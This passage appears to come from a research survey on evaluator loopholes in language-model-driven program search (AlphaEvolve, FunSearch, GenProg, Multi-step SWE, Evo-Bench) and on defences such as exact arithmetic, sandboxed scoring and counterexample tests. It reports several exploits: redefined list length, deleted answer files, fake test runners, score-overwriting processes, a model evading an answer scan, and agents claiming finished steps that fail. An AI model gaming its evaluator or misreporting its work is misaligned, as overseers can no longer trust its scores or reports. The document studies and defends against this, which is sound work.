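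The best policies from two runs each scored 95.6 when they were supposed to be discarding 88% of the cache, compared with 95.7 for the full cache. Both policies were keeping every token because the language model had deleted a few characters from the line of code that cut the ranked list down to its top entries. After Poudel and colleagues restored those characters, one policy scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, a difference the flaw had hidden.

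The second failure happened in a longer run. Poudel and colleagues had moved the function that picks the top entries outside the region marked as editable, but the same deletion appeared there. The default prompt did not mention the markers, and the search software did not reject edits outside them.

### Candidates that change the measurement

An evaluator often runs a candidate's code while measuring it. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, an AlphaEvolve user describes a program that "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". Python's standard length function calls a method on the list itself, so a program can change the result by defining its own kind of list with a different method.

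Suppose a candidate program returns a cap set as a list, and the evaluator uses the list's length as the score. The program could return a list that contains only three vectors but has a length method that always gives 1,000. The three vectors pass the validity check, and the program scores 1,000.

A candidate may also have access to the evaluator's files. In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many clearly broken programs suddenly received perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the files, and the evaluator gave a perfect score whenever they were missing, so every other candidate then received one too.

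Programs that edit their own code can also exploit a proxy score. In EURISKO, one heuristic claimed credit that belonged to other rules, and agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed their score.

### Unreliable judges and familiar tests

Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve exploited. When a language model does the scoring, even a low error rate can be a problem, because a search tries so many candidates. Suppose a judge accepts every good answer and 1% of bad ones, and only one candidate in 1,000 is good. About ten of every 11 candidates it accepts are then bad. The search then generates new candidates from the bad ones as well, and these are likely to share whatever misled the judge.

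Evolved programs can also fit the test instances instead of the task. Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues evolved small neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored almost all their sensory input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could do well by eating every second object.

Charles Ofria wanted to keep simulated organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent, but the copying rates eventually rose anyway. Lehman and colleagues report that the test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. Ofria then switched the test to the random inputs used in the normal environment. The organisms now carried out the tasks that sped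 up copying only part of the time, so some of them still passed the test.

An evolved program can overfit its proxy score without exploiting a bug. The best genuine policy that Poudel and colleagues found scored 84.6 on the benchmark used in the search, which mostly tests whether a model can retrieve facts from a long prompt. An older method called ExpectedAttention scored 42.2. This advantage did not carry over to multiple-choice questions about long documents, where, at slightly milder compression, the evolved policy got 18.7% right and ExpectedAttention got 26.4%. Guessing would give 25%, so neither result is good.

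### What the flaws look like from outside

Each kind of flaw tends to leave its own trace in the results.

| Flaw | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| Condition checked only at sample points | The score beats a proven limit, or the condition fails between the points |
| Numerical tolerance or error | The gain is about as small as the tolerance, or it disappears when the evaluator uses more digits |
| Degenerate answer | The output is empty, constant or nearly the same for every input |
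| Unenforced output rule | The output has the wrong size, or the score matches what is possible without the rule |
| Redefined data type | The reported length differs from the number of items in the list |
| Unreliable judge | The grade changes when the same answer is graded again or reworded |
| Overfitting to test instances | The score falls on new instances, or when the order of the old ones changes |

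A sudden jump in performance can be another clue, since Feldt's landings and GenProg's perfect scores both appeared that way. None of these signs is conclusive. Genuine discoveries can also arrive suddenly, and the collection by Lehman and colleagues includes a category of valid solutions that researchers had thought impossible. A program that gains a little from a numerical tolerance also looks just like one making slow, legitimate progress. One AlphaEvolve user in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

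### How one inflated score spreads

An inflated score does the most damage when it determines which programs are chosen for breeding. Suppose FunSearch is choosing at random among 101 groups of programs, where 100 have the same score and one scores 10 points higher because of a loophole. At a temperature of 1, that group is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be picked as any other, so it gets 99.5% of the draws.

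Rules that use only the ranking limit the effect but do not remove it. Ishibashi and colleagues divided the population into five groups, called islands, with at most five programs each. They drew 70% of parents from the top fifth of an island by score. On a full island, the top fifth is a single program, so one program with an inflated score would supply 70% of the parents. Its offspring could inherit the exploit and replace the other programs there. After every 50 new programs, the system also copied the top programs to neighbouring islands, which would spread the exploit to the rest of the population.

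Once some programs exploit the proxy score, programs that solve the actual problem have little chance of being selected. In circle packing, an improvement from 2.635 to 2.636 would be a real advance, but the improved program would still rank below every program that scores 10¹⁰ through an exploit.

In the longer run by Poudel and colleagues, the search lost good work this way. At iteration 1,073, it had found a genuine policy that scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of their best one. At iteration 1,264, a policy that kept the whole cache scored 95.6 and replaced it as the leader. The search did not retain the genuine policy, so they had to go back to the earlier result to report it.

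An inflated score does not always ruin a search. Ishibashi and colleagues ran their stronger model without screening and afterwards ignored all scores above 3. The best remaining total was 2.63599, the same as in the best screened run. Their best scores therefore do not support their conclusion that screening helped the stronger model. The genuine solution may have appeared before the exploits took over, or on an island they had not reached.

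### What changes when a language model writes the edits

The older cases show that random edits are enough to find an exploit, but the variation operator in those systems limited which programs could evolve. In classical genetic programming, every edit rearranges functions the user chose, so a program can't define a new type of list unless the user supplied the means. Such a definition also has to be almost complete before it affects the score, and random edits are very unlikely to produce it in one step.

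A language model can write the whole definition in a single edit. Its training data includes a great deal of test code and the usual ways programs measure length, read files or handle errors. A coding agent can also open the evaluator's code, run it and try again. The designer therefore has to consider anything the programming language allows, not just combinations of a few known functions. The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* had an automated critic that looked for common exploits before a run started, but new ones still emerged during the search.

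More capable models may also find more exploits. In the circle-packing experiments by Ishibashi and colleagues, a second model inspected each new program and flagged those that seemed to exploit the evaluator. It flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's programs in one setup and 16.6% in another, but none of the weaker model's roughly 380 programs. This fits the idea that exploits take skill, but the evidence is thin. Each setup was run only twice, on a single problem, and related programs can share an exploit, so they are not independent cases. The rates also depend on how well the second model detected exploits.

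*The artificial life lesson*, an essay on a software company's blog, is more hopeful. It argues that a language model, unlike a random edit, can consider whether a change serves the program's purpose or only raises the score. This is plausible and may well make exploits rarer, but even a rare exploit matters because selection will favour it as soon as it appears. If one edit in 1,000 contains an exploit, a run of 3,000 edits has a 95% chance of producing at least one. A language model can also introduce an exploit by accident. In the cache experiments, the edit that removed the limit on tokens was only a few characters long and could easily have been a mistake.

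## Closing loopholes and checking that a high score is real

A single exploit can take over a search, so designers usually combine several defences. They build some into the evaluator before the run and use others to screen programs during it. The slowest checks are worth running only on the winning program.

### Recomputing the score from raw data

The simplest defence is to take only data from a candidate program and have the evaluator compute the score itself. For a cap set, the program writes its vectors to a text file. The evaluator reads the digits, rejects anything other than 0, 1 or 2, removes duplicates, checks that no three vectors sum to zero modulo 3, and counts the vectors. A list with a false length method can't raise the score, because the evaluator never calls that method.

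The checks themselves can also contain loopholes. Floating-point arithmetic has a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and testing whether NaN is less than another number always returns false. An evaluator that rejects two circles if the distance between their centers is less than the sum of their radii will therefore accept circles whose positions are NaN. In the 26-circle problem, the evaluator should first confirm that all 78 numbers (two coordinates and a radius for each circle) are finite.

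A known limit makes another good check. The circles' areas add up to at most 1, the area of the square, so the squares of the radii add up to at most 1/π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the radii is then at most

√(26/π) ≈ 2.877.

One line of code can reject every score above that. Ishibashi and colleagues used a similar cutoff of 3, but only when reporting results from their unscreened runs. Such a limit rejects a score of 10¹⁰ but not a false score of 2.64.

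Other output checks enforce rules that seem too obvious to state, such as that a sorted list must contain the original items. A designer can find missing rules by scoring useless programs before the run, such as one that returns nothing and one that always returns the same value. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) builds this idea into a benchmark of 69 programming tasks, in which AI agents extend their own code over 5 to 15 steps. In one task, the agent writes a program that lays out web pages. Most elements on a page share the same display setting, so a program that always outputs that setting would get many values right. The evaluator therefore gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are correct.

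These checks take almost no computing time, but all-or-nothing credit makes the score sparser. A designer may want to keep partial credit for selection and use the strict rule to decide what counts as a solution.

### Arithmetic without a tolerance

Evaluators allow small overlaps between circles because of rounding, but they often don't need to. Every finite floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so a computer can test

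(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²

exactly. If the largest overlap is ε, the evaluator can subtract ε/2 from every radius and score the repaired packing. A program that added ε/2 to each radius of a valid packing then ends up with its original score.

Exact fractions do not work for square roots, sines or π. Interval arithmetic handles these by replacing each number with lower and upper limits that are certain to contain it. Every operation rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the final interval always contains the true result.

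The intervals can be much wider than necessary. On the interval from 0 to 1, x − x² is never negative. But interval arithmetic treats x and x² as if they could vary separately, so it computes

[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

Interval arithmetic gives x − x² a lower limit of −1 on [0, 1], although the function is never negative there. Splitting [0, 1] into n equal pieces raises this limit to −1/n, which still does not prove that the function is never negative. Writing the same function as x(1 − x) gives [0, 1] · [0, 1] = [0, 1], which proves it in one step. An evaluator that uses interval arithmetic may therefore reject a valid candidate because of how its formula is written.

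Interval arithmetic also takes at least twice as much computation as ordinary arithmetic, since it tracks both a lower and an upper bound. A sensible compromise is to use ordinary arithmetic for most candidates and rigorous arithmetic for any that would set a new record. Neither exact nor interval arithmetic helps if the formula itself is wrong.

### From sample points to a bound

Rigorous arithmetic at eleven sample points still leaves out the points between them. If the slope of f is never steeper than L and the grid points are h apart, every point is within h/2 of a grid point. Between grid points, f can therefore fall by at most Lh/2:

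f(x) ≥ (lowest value on the grid) − Lh/2.

The function −sin²(10πx), which exploited the eleven-point check, has the slope −10π sin(20πx), so L = 10π, or about 31.4. Its lowest value on the grid is 0. With h = 0.1, the bound is

0 − 31.4 · 0.1/2 ≈ −1.57.

The true minimum is −1, so the bound is correct but not tight. The evaluator cannot certify that the function is non-negative, so it should not accept the function as valid.

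L has to be derived from the function's formula. For example, the slope of a sum of terms aₖ sin(kx) can't exceed the sum of k|aₖ|. Estimating L from the slopes at the grid points would bring back the flaw, since the slope of −sin²(10πx) is zero at all eleven of them.

The evaluator can also use the bound to repair a candidate. Adding 1.57 to the function makes it non-negative everywhere and raises its integral from −0.5 to about 1.07. Lower scores are better in this task, so the repaired function scores worse than the constant 0. Multiplying the original function by 1,000 no longer helps, because L grows by the same factor.

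This check requires a finer grid. The function 0.1 + sin²(10πx) is valid and has the same L, but certifying it requires Lh/2 to be at most 0.1, which takes about 160 grid points. A similar function of three variables would need millions. A valid function that touches zero may never pass, however fine the grid. Restricting candidates to step functions avoids these problems because the evaluator can check every height.

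### Keeping candidates away from the evaluator

Recomputing a score achieves little if the candidate can edit the file that stores it. Multi-step SWE runs its evaluator in a separate, isolated container on a copy of the agent's work. The evaluator rebuilds the program from source and runs it under a user account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the score. Before computing the score, it also stops any processes the agent left running. If the build fails or some tests don't run, the score is zero. The GenProg evaluator, by contrast, gave perfect scores when its answer files were missing.

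Self-improving systems are harder to isolate, because a program that improves another program needs information about what went wrong. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on improving a harness, the code that gives an AI agent its instructions and tools. The model that edits the harness can read the answers to 160 validation tasks, but the agent that uses the harness cannot. For each task, the agent gets a read-only copy of the harness, the task without its answer, and an empty workspace. The scoring code runs outside both the model's and the agent's environments.

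Some of these tasks require web searches, so Huang and colleagues could not block the internet. Instead, they scanned everything the agent retrieved for known benchmark answers and scored any trial where they found one as zero. A scan for fixed patterns misses paraphrased or encoded text, so they also had a language model review the complete logs. This review showed that MiniMax M3, one of the nine models, had evaded the scan. They set the affected trials to zero and recalculated the model's score.

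Isolation takes a fair amount of engineering and slows down each evaluation, which matters when a search tests thousands of small programs. It also doesn't close loopholes in the scoring rule, so a program in a sealed container can still exploit one by, for example, returning an empty list.

### Attacking the evaluator before the run

Zeng and colleagues also tried to earn full marks on their own tasks without doing the work. Several of these attacks succeeded against early versions of the evaluators:

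| Attack | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| A background process overwrites the score | Full marks | The score travels through a channel that the agent cannot write to |
| The agent's code includes a fake test runner that reports every test as passed | Full marks | The evaluator's own test runner takes priority |
| A program reads the expected outputs from disk | 62 of 133 tests passed | Only the system administrator's account can read them |
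| A function stores its outputs and returns them when an input repeats | 194-fold speedup, against 38-fold for the reference solution | The evaluator changes the inputs on every timed call |

They tested each fix against the attack and against a correct reference solution. The second test is easy to forget but important, because a check that rejects good programs can do as much harm as a loophole.

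Anyone planning a mathematical search can do the same by spending an hour, or some language model calls, trying to get a record score without solving the problem. Finding no loopholes this way doesn't prove that none exist. The automated critic that AlphaEvolve's mathematicians used before their runs missed some, so the search itself also needs monitoring.

### Reviewing programs before they breed

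In Vesper, the search system that Ishibashi and colleagues built, the second model inspects each program after scoring. If the model flags a program as an exploit, Vesper does not use that program as a parent. This check can catch exploits that nobody wrote a rule against.

The review seems to have kept out the worst cases, since the stronger model's highest accepted score was 2.63599 with it and more than 10¹⁰ without it. But Ishibashi and colleagues give no independent count of real exploits, so we can't tell from the flag rates for that model (7.8% and 16.6%) how many exploits the reviewer missed or how many legitimate programs it rejected.

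Both errors matter. Suppose 80 of 1,000 programs contain an exploit, and the reviewer catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the valid programs. It flags 76 exploits and 46 valid programs, so more than a third of its flags are false alarms. Four exploits get through, and one is enough to take over the search. The reviewer may also be more likely to flag valid programs that are unusual, so the system should store flagged programs for a person to check instead of deleting them.

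The reviewer flagged none of the weaker model's roughly 380 programs, which is some indirect evidence that it rarely raises false alarms. If those programs were independent, its false-alarm rate on them would be below about 0.8%, with 95% confidence. But they are related, and the rate could be higher for the stronger model's code. The reviewer was also the weaker model itself, which makes missed exploits more likely.

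Reviewing uses part of the token budget. With the same number of tokens, the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs when the review was on (338 instead of 452 in one setup, and 568 instead of 742 in the other). For circle packing, the 2.877 limit would have stopped the enormous scores with almost no computation. A language model's review is more useful for catching exploits that produce believable scores.

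### Turning wrong answers into tests

A designer who can state the goal precisely doesn't have to rely on a reviewer's judgement. *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming* (Krawiec, Błądek and Swan, 2017) starts with a formal specification instead of a list of tests. For example, if a program should find the larger of two whole numbers x and y, the specification says that its output must be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them.

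An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, can check a candidate's code without running it. The solver searches for an input on which the output breaks the specification. If no such input exists, the candidate is correct for every input and the evolutionary search ends. If the solver finds one, that input becomes a new test for the whole population.

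*Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming* (Błądek, Krawiec and Swan, 2018), a longer follow-up, gives the example of a candidate program that returns the smaller of x and y. The candidate passes a test with x = y = 0, but the solver returns the counterexample x = −1, y = 0, for which the candidate gives −1 instead of 0.

In the 2017 experiments, Krawiec and colleagues compared the solver's tests with random ones on 12 small tasks. With the same number of candidates, the difference was small. Under lexicase selection, both methods solved ten tasks in every run. But the random tests often took much longer, partly because the search accumulated more of them. When both methods had the same computing time, the solver's tests were clearly better on several tasks:

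| Task | Runs solved with solver's tests | Runs solved with random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Are three numbers an arithmetic series? | 100% | 0% |
| Are four numbers in ascending order? | 100% | 3% |
| Where does a number belong in a sorted list of two? | 100% | 10% |
| Maximum of four numbers | 100% | 90% |
| Median of three numbers | 100% | 97% |

The first row is probably due to how rarely random tests include an arithmetic series. Three random whole numbers between −100 and 100 form one only about once in 400 attempts, so a program that always answers "no" passes nearly every random test. The solver, however, can easily find a series.

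Neither method solved the third task for a list of four numbers. Krawiec and colleagues conclude that their method does not scale well to all problems. The search still has to find a correct program before the solver can prove it correct.

The follow-up measured average solver times of 0.03 to 0.35 seconds per program, with occasional cases of up to 30 seconds. At 0.1 seconds each, checking 50,000 programs takes about 83 minutes. Checking only programs that pass all the current tests saves time but produces new tests more slowly. In the 2017 experiments with ordinary tournament selection, 83% of runs that checked every program solved the maximum-of-four task, compared with 23% of runs that checked selectively. With equal computing time, the selective runs reached 100%, while the runs that checked every program stayed at 83%.

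*Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking* (2014) had already described using a solver's results in the fitness function, though only for programs without loops. Błądek and colleagues extended the method to text manipulation and tested it on 24 tasks. It took longer than exact methods of program synthesis but produced shorter programs. A later "informal" version uses training examples from the user instead of a specification, but it no longer proves that the programs are correct.

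The method only closes gaps between the tests and the specification. If the specification for a sorting program doesn't require the original items to appear in the output, the solver will find no counterexample to a program that always returns an empty list.

### Fresh instances and a second checker

After a run, the first check on a program that should work for many inputs is to test it on held-out instances. Evo-Bench has 448 of these, and Huang and colleagues score them only once the final harness is frozen. They give both scores for three of the lower-scoring models:

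| Model improving the harness | Final score on validation tasks | Score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 45.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.6 | 39.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 45.9 | 38.7 |

The drops of 3.5 to 7.2 points may partly reflect overfitting, but the held-out tasks could also be slightly harder, even though Huang and colleagues balanced the two sets by difficulty. To separate these explanations, a designer can score the starting program on both sets and compare how much the evolved program improves on it in each. Noise also matters, since three identical copies of a harness in one run got validation scores that differed by up to 2.2 points.

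Held-out instances are a reliable check only while they have no influence on the search. If the designer sees a poor held-out score, changes the setup and runs the search again, those instances have influenced the result and the next check needs new ones. Held-out instances also cannot reveal an exploit that works on every instance, such as a changed length function. When the search is for a single object, such as an eight-dimensional cap set, there are no other instances to test.

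In those cases, someone can write a second evaluator that reads the winning object from a file. They should work from the problem statement, not the first evaluator's code. Ideally, they are not the person who wrote the first evaluator, and they use another programming language. Two independent evaluators are unlikely to contain the same coding error, although both may be based on the same misreading of the problem.

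In Multi-step SWE, the same agent wrote both the program and its checks. When an agent reported that a step was complete and mentioned no problems, the evaluator still failed that step 57% of the time. To pass a test it had written itself, one agent put the arguments of an email command in the wrong order, which violated the official standard in its workspace. Zeng and colleagues found that agents compared their results with an independent reference more often in successful runs.

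A person should also inspect the winning object. Inspecting every candidate would take too long, but checking a few winners is practical and can show whether a result is new as well as whether it is valid. Georgiev and colleagues examined AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional Kakeya construction and found that, after simple changes of variable, it matched a published one exactly except on a three-dimensional part of the space.

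### From a pattern to a Lean proof

Only a proof can establish a result meant to hold for infinitely many cases. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional Kakeya construction has a proof, and its smallest case is easy to check by hand.

Let p be a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, let S be the set of squares modulo p, including 0, and let g = (p − 1)/4. AlphaEvolve's set contains all points of the form

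(x, (a + b)/2 − x² − g, (a − b)/2),

where x is any number modulo p and a and b are in S. It also contains some extra points with x = 0. For p = 5, S consists of 0, 1 and 4. That gives nine pairs (a, b), and so nine points for each x. The four layers with x ≠ 0 contain 36 points in total, and the layer with x = 0 contains 17 once the extra points are included. The total is 53.

This agrees with Deep Think's formula. Similar matches at other primes gave Georgiev and colleagues some confidence in Deep Think's written proof, which AlphaProof then formalized in Lean.

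This worked in three dimensions because the proof was long but elementary. It consisted mostly of counting overlapping sets, and Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, already contained all the necessary facts. The team used AlphaProof in this way for only one result.

In four dimensions, the size formula is

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 + O(p^(3/2)).

The last term is an error of at most some constant times p^(3/2). It comes from elliptic curves, whose number of points modulo p varies irregularly from one prime to the next. Because the formula doesn't specify the constant, no finite list of set sizes can disprove it, so the numerical check used in three dimensions no longer works. The elliptic curves also made the proof too hard for AlphaProof.

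A result can also be too complicated to prove in its original form. For a related problem about Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve built a promising construction from surfaces that Deep Think had difficulty analysing. The team replaced them with simpler surfaces, added ideas from probability and found a better construction. The score had measured only the size of the set, so it did not reward constructions that were easy to prove.

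### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone defines a cap set as a set in which no three vectors sum to zero, but forgets to say that the three must be different. Modulo 3, v + v + v = 0 for every vector v, so only the empty set meets this definition. Lean would then correctly accept a very short proof that no cap set in eight dimensions has more than 512 vectors, but the result wouldn't apply to real cap sets.

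Lean's conventions can cause similar mistakes. For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 and dividing by zero gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different there.

A well-known case of a formal statement that missed the intended problem dates from late 2025, when Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Problem 124 on a public list of Erdős's questions. One example of the problem uses the numbers 3, 4 and 7 and asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7. The version that Aristotle proved allows the zeroth power of each number, which is 1. The available powers, in order, are then

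1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

Each number in this list is at most one more than the sum of the numbers before it, so by Brown's criterion every positive whole number is a sum of some of them. The harder version excludes the 1s, and this argument does not settle it. Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had left out a key condition in two of the three papers that pose the problem. The mistake therefore came from the published wording, not the translation into Lean, but a proof checker cannot detect either kind of mistake.

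People should still read the formal statement, which is usually much quicker than reading the proof. They can also test the definitions on known examples. For example, with the faulty definition of a cap set, an attempt to prove that FunSearch's 512 vectors form one would fail immediately.

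## A worked example from algebraic geometry

In 2026 the geometer Gergely Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to look for a ranking function, a quantity that keeps falling while a singular shape is repaired step by step. Such a function would show that the repair always ends. The search took roughly eleven runs, and Bérczi described both the scores that failed and the final one.

### Repairing a singular shape

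The curve y² = x³ comes to a sharp point at the origin. Points like this, where a shape has a corner or crosses itself, are singular. *An ML approach to resolution of singularities* (Bérczi, Fan and Zeng, 2023) describes resolution as replacing the singular points with smooth ones while keeping the rest of the shape unchanged.

The basic tool is the blow-up, which replaces a point with a line that has one point for each direction through the old one. Substituting y = xt, where t is the slope, turns the equation of the curve above into x²t² = x³. Dividing by x² leaves t² = x, a smooth parabola. The factor x² belongs to the inserted line, and geometers keep a record of such factors, called the boundary.

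Harder shapes need many blow-ups, and the number depends heavily on where each one is made. To prove that the process ends, mathematicians assign the shape a rank made of whole numbers and show that the rank keeps falling, which it cannot do forever. The simplest rank is the order, the lowest degree of any term in the equation. It is 2 for y² − x³ and 1 for t² − x, and order 1 means the point is smooth.

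Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that every shape can be resolved in characteristic zero, which covers the rational, real and complex numbers. In characteristic p, where adding 1 to itself p times gives 0, the known ranks can fail. For example, the derivative of x² is 2x, which is zero in characteristic 2, so derivatives miss information that the classical proofs rely on. In one standard example of what geometers call the kangaroo phenomenon, the order stays at 2 while the secondary number used to break the tie rises from 2 to 3.

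Resolution in characteristic p is known for surfaces and threefolds, but the general case has long been open. Tian (2026), in *Resolution of Singularities in Positive Characteristic*, claims a full proof in nine parts and nearly 800 pages. No independent confirmation seems to have appeared yet. To argue that the process ends, Tian tracks the history of earlier blow-ups instead of attaching a number to each point. So even if the proof is correct, it would not supply the kind of function Bérczi was looking for.

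### What the simulator does

Bérczi wrote a toy simulator of blow-ups that keeps only the exponents of each term, discards the coefficients and always chooses the next blow-up by the same fixed rule. He says it is not a faithful model of resolution. AlphaEvolve could change the ranking function but not the simulator.

On simple shapes the rule is easy to follow. For z³ + x⁶ + w⁶ in characteristic 3, each step takes the largest pure power of a variable other than z, lowers its exponent by 3, and adds 3 to that variable's boundary count. It also erases the counts of variables that the step does not involve. Taking x first when there is a tie gives:

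| Step | What remains | Boundary total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | z³ + x⁶ + w⁶ | 0 |
| 1 | z³ + x³ + w⁶ | 3 |
| 2 | z³ + x³ + w³ | 3 |
| 3 | z³ + w³ | 3 |
| 4 | z³ | 3 |
| 5 | z³ | 3 |
| 6 | z³ | 6 |
| 30 | z³ | 78 |

Each blow-up turns z³ into x³z³ or w³z³ and then divides out the new factor, so z³ never disappears. Once z³ is the only term left, a fallback rule for z applies at every step, leaving z³ unchanged and adding 3 to the count for z. The rule first applies at step 5, where the total stays at 3 only because the same step erases the count of 3 for w.

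A simulation stops after 30 steps, or earlier if no remaining term contains z. Bérczi calls that earlier stopping point the monomial phase, because the rest of the repair is then combinatorial.

At each step the simulator turns the current shape into a list of numbers, such as its order, the number of terms of lowest degree, and the boundary total. By the end, the list had 26 numbers. A candidate is a function that turns this list into a rank, which is usually several numbers compared in order, with later ones used only to break ties.

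### Two early changes to the score

The first evaluators required the rank to fall at every step, as it does in the characteristic zero proofs, but this was too strict even for the toy problem. On many shapes, the useful signals stay level for several steps or get worse before they improve, so the evaluators rejected any candidate that tolerated a pause. The candidates that scored well tended to consist of fragile special cases.

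Bérczi replaced this with a weaker condition: the best rank so far must improve at least once in every m = 5 steps. Suppose a rank runs

10, 10, 11, 9, 9, 8.

It fails the strict rule at the first step but passes the new one, because the best value drops from 10 to 9 and then to 8 within five steps. The new rule still forces the repair to finish in about 50 steps, since a whole-number rank that starts at 10 can reach a new best value at most ten times.

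Some early candidates then scored well by reading a signal that grew with time. For example, a rank of 1,000 minus the step number falls at every step, whatever happens to the shape, so it easily satisfies any rule about descent. Bérczi responded by requiring candidates to be pure, meaning that the rank may depend only on the inputs for the current shape and not on history, clocks or random numbers. The evaluator called each function twice on the same inputs and rejected it if the outputs differed.

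Other conditions tied the rank to visible progress. The rank's first number had to be zero in the monomial phase and positive before it. Bérczi penalized a candidate heavily if its rank did not fall when the order did, and less heavily if its rank did not fall when a second, boundary-adjusted order did. He does not claim that a true ranking function must obey these last two rules, but he added them because the search otherwise found functions that did not register obvious progress. He also scored candidates in stages, starting with an easy part of the test set and ending with all of it.

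### From 14 solved cases to 71

The first benchmark covered characteristics 2, 3, 5 and 7 and several dimensions. It had 24 shapes designed by hand to cause particular kinds of trouble and 60 generated at random. After a long run, the best candidate solved only 14 of the 84, with 1,668 violations in total and one stall of 28 steps. Different families of shapes failed for different reasons, and Bérczi concluded that the benchmark was too ambitious.

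He narrowed it to four variables, characteristic 3 and, with a few exceptions, equations that start with z³. The new set had 71 cases, some of them built to produce late surprises, such as a high-degree term that drops to a low degree only after several steps.

The test set had fewer distinct polynomials than cases. Eighteen cases are three polynomials with their terms listed in every possible order, which tests whether a candidate depends on how the simulator breaks ties. Some others are exact repeats. Ignoring the order of terms, there are 47 different polynomials, and z³ + x⁶ + y⁶ + w⁶ appears nine times.

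After 26 hours, AlphaEvolve found a function that solved all 71 cases with no violations. It returned two numbers, the second a weighted sum of four quantities, with weights as large as 284,669,250. This sum is hard to interpret and is not a whole number, so the usual argument that the process must end does not apply. Bérczi therefore required candidates to return the five quantities separately, along with a rule for rounding them to whole numbers. A 24-hour run again solved all 71 cases.

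### Counterexamples and the 100-case set

Bérczi used GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, to search outside the benchmark for shapes on which the functions failed, and it found one for each function.

The first targeted the 26-hour function with its packed sum written out as separate numbers. On a shape with extra powers of z, the second number reached zero, its lowest possible value, at step 2. It then stayed positive for more than ten steps, so no later rank could beat the one from step 2, and even a window of ten would have been too short.

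The second counterexample defeated the whole-number version:

z³ + x¹² + y⁶ + w⁹y⁴ + x⁹y⁸w¹⁰.

At step 4 its rank was (3, 915, 522, 5000, 220), and none of the next five steps improved on that. By step 9 it was (3, 999, 511, 4770, 210). The last three numbers were better than at step 4, but the rank was worse because the first number that differs decides a dictionary comparison, and the second number had risen from 915 to 999.

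Bérczi added this shape and 28 others to the benchmark, for a total of 100. The new cases included variations on the counterexample, ten shapes with many mixed terms, and one with the very uneven exponents 4, 100 and 6. He also replaced the main score, which had been a weighted count of violations, with

2 × (cases solved) − Σ tanh(violations/10),

where the sum runs over all the cases. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off just below 1, so a failing case can never cost more than 1 point, however badly it fails.

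Suppose a candidate solves 98 cases and fails the other two, with 2 violations on one and 30 on the other. One edit solves the case with 2 violations. A different edit leaves that case unchanged and cuts the other from 30 violations to 1.

| Candidate | Cases solved | Violations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 98 | 2 and 30 | 196 − 0.197 − 0.995 = 194.81 |
| First edit | 99 | 0 and 30 | 198 − 0.995 = 197.01 |
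| Second edit | 98 | 2 and 1 | 196 − 0.197 − 0.100 = 195.70 |

A plain count of violations would rank the second edit higher, because it has 3 violations and the first has 30. The new score ranks the first higher. It will always rank solving one case above improving one failing case, because a solved case adds 2 points and an improvement on one failing case adds less than 1. But large improvements on three failing cases can together add nearly 3 points, which is more than one solved case adds.

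The score also barely distinguishes between candidates that fail badly. Reducing the violations on one case from 30 to 25 raises it by less than 0.01. This mattered less here because Bérczi started the run from the function that had solved the 71 cases. After about four hours, AlphaEvolve had found a function that solved all 100 cases with no violations, under the same rounding rule and five-step window. The function's rank never stayed the same for more than two steps in a row.

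### What changed besides the score

Better scoring rules explain only part of the progress. Bérczi also narrowed the benchmark, changed the form of the answer and, for the last run, supplied a much better starting program. Seven of the 26 inputs were added later, one of the others came from AlphaEvolve's suggestions, and at least one had a bug that he had to fix.

He considers the inputs that describe the boundary among the most important changes. Candidates had no memory of earlier steps, so the boundary was the only trace of those steps available to them. The long stalls disappeared once these inputs and a few others were available. But the benchmark had also become narrower, and without a run that changes only one of these things, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

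All of this except the starting program is part of the evaluator in the broad sense. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a companion paper about three other problems, Bérczi writes that changing the evaluator "changes the meaning of the experiment". By that standard, 14 of 84, 71 of 71 and 100 of 100 are results on different problems, so they don't show progress on a single problem.

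### What 100 out of 100 establishes

Bérczi presents two conjectures as the main results. The first is that the five-number form of the 26-hour function satisfies the descent rule on a restricted family of shapes, z³ + g + z²h, where g and h do not involve z. The second is that some whole-number function built from the 26 inputs works for a similar family in four variables and characteristic 3, and that the 100-case function also extends to further mixed terms of any degree. He stresses that the evidence for the second is a finite set of computations. Even a proof would apply only to the toy simulator, and someone would still have to connect it to real blow-ups.

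The published rules also give a more specific reason for caution. In the table for z³ + x⁶ + w⁶, only the boundary total changes from step 5 to step 30, growing by 3 at each step. The other 25 inputs are constant, so a pure function can keep improving its rank only by reading that total, which acts as a step counter. The purity test cannot detect this because the total is one of the inputs.

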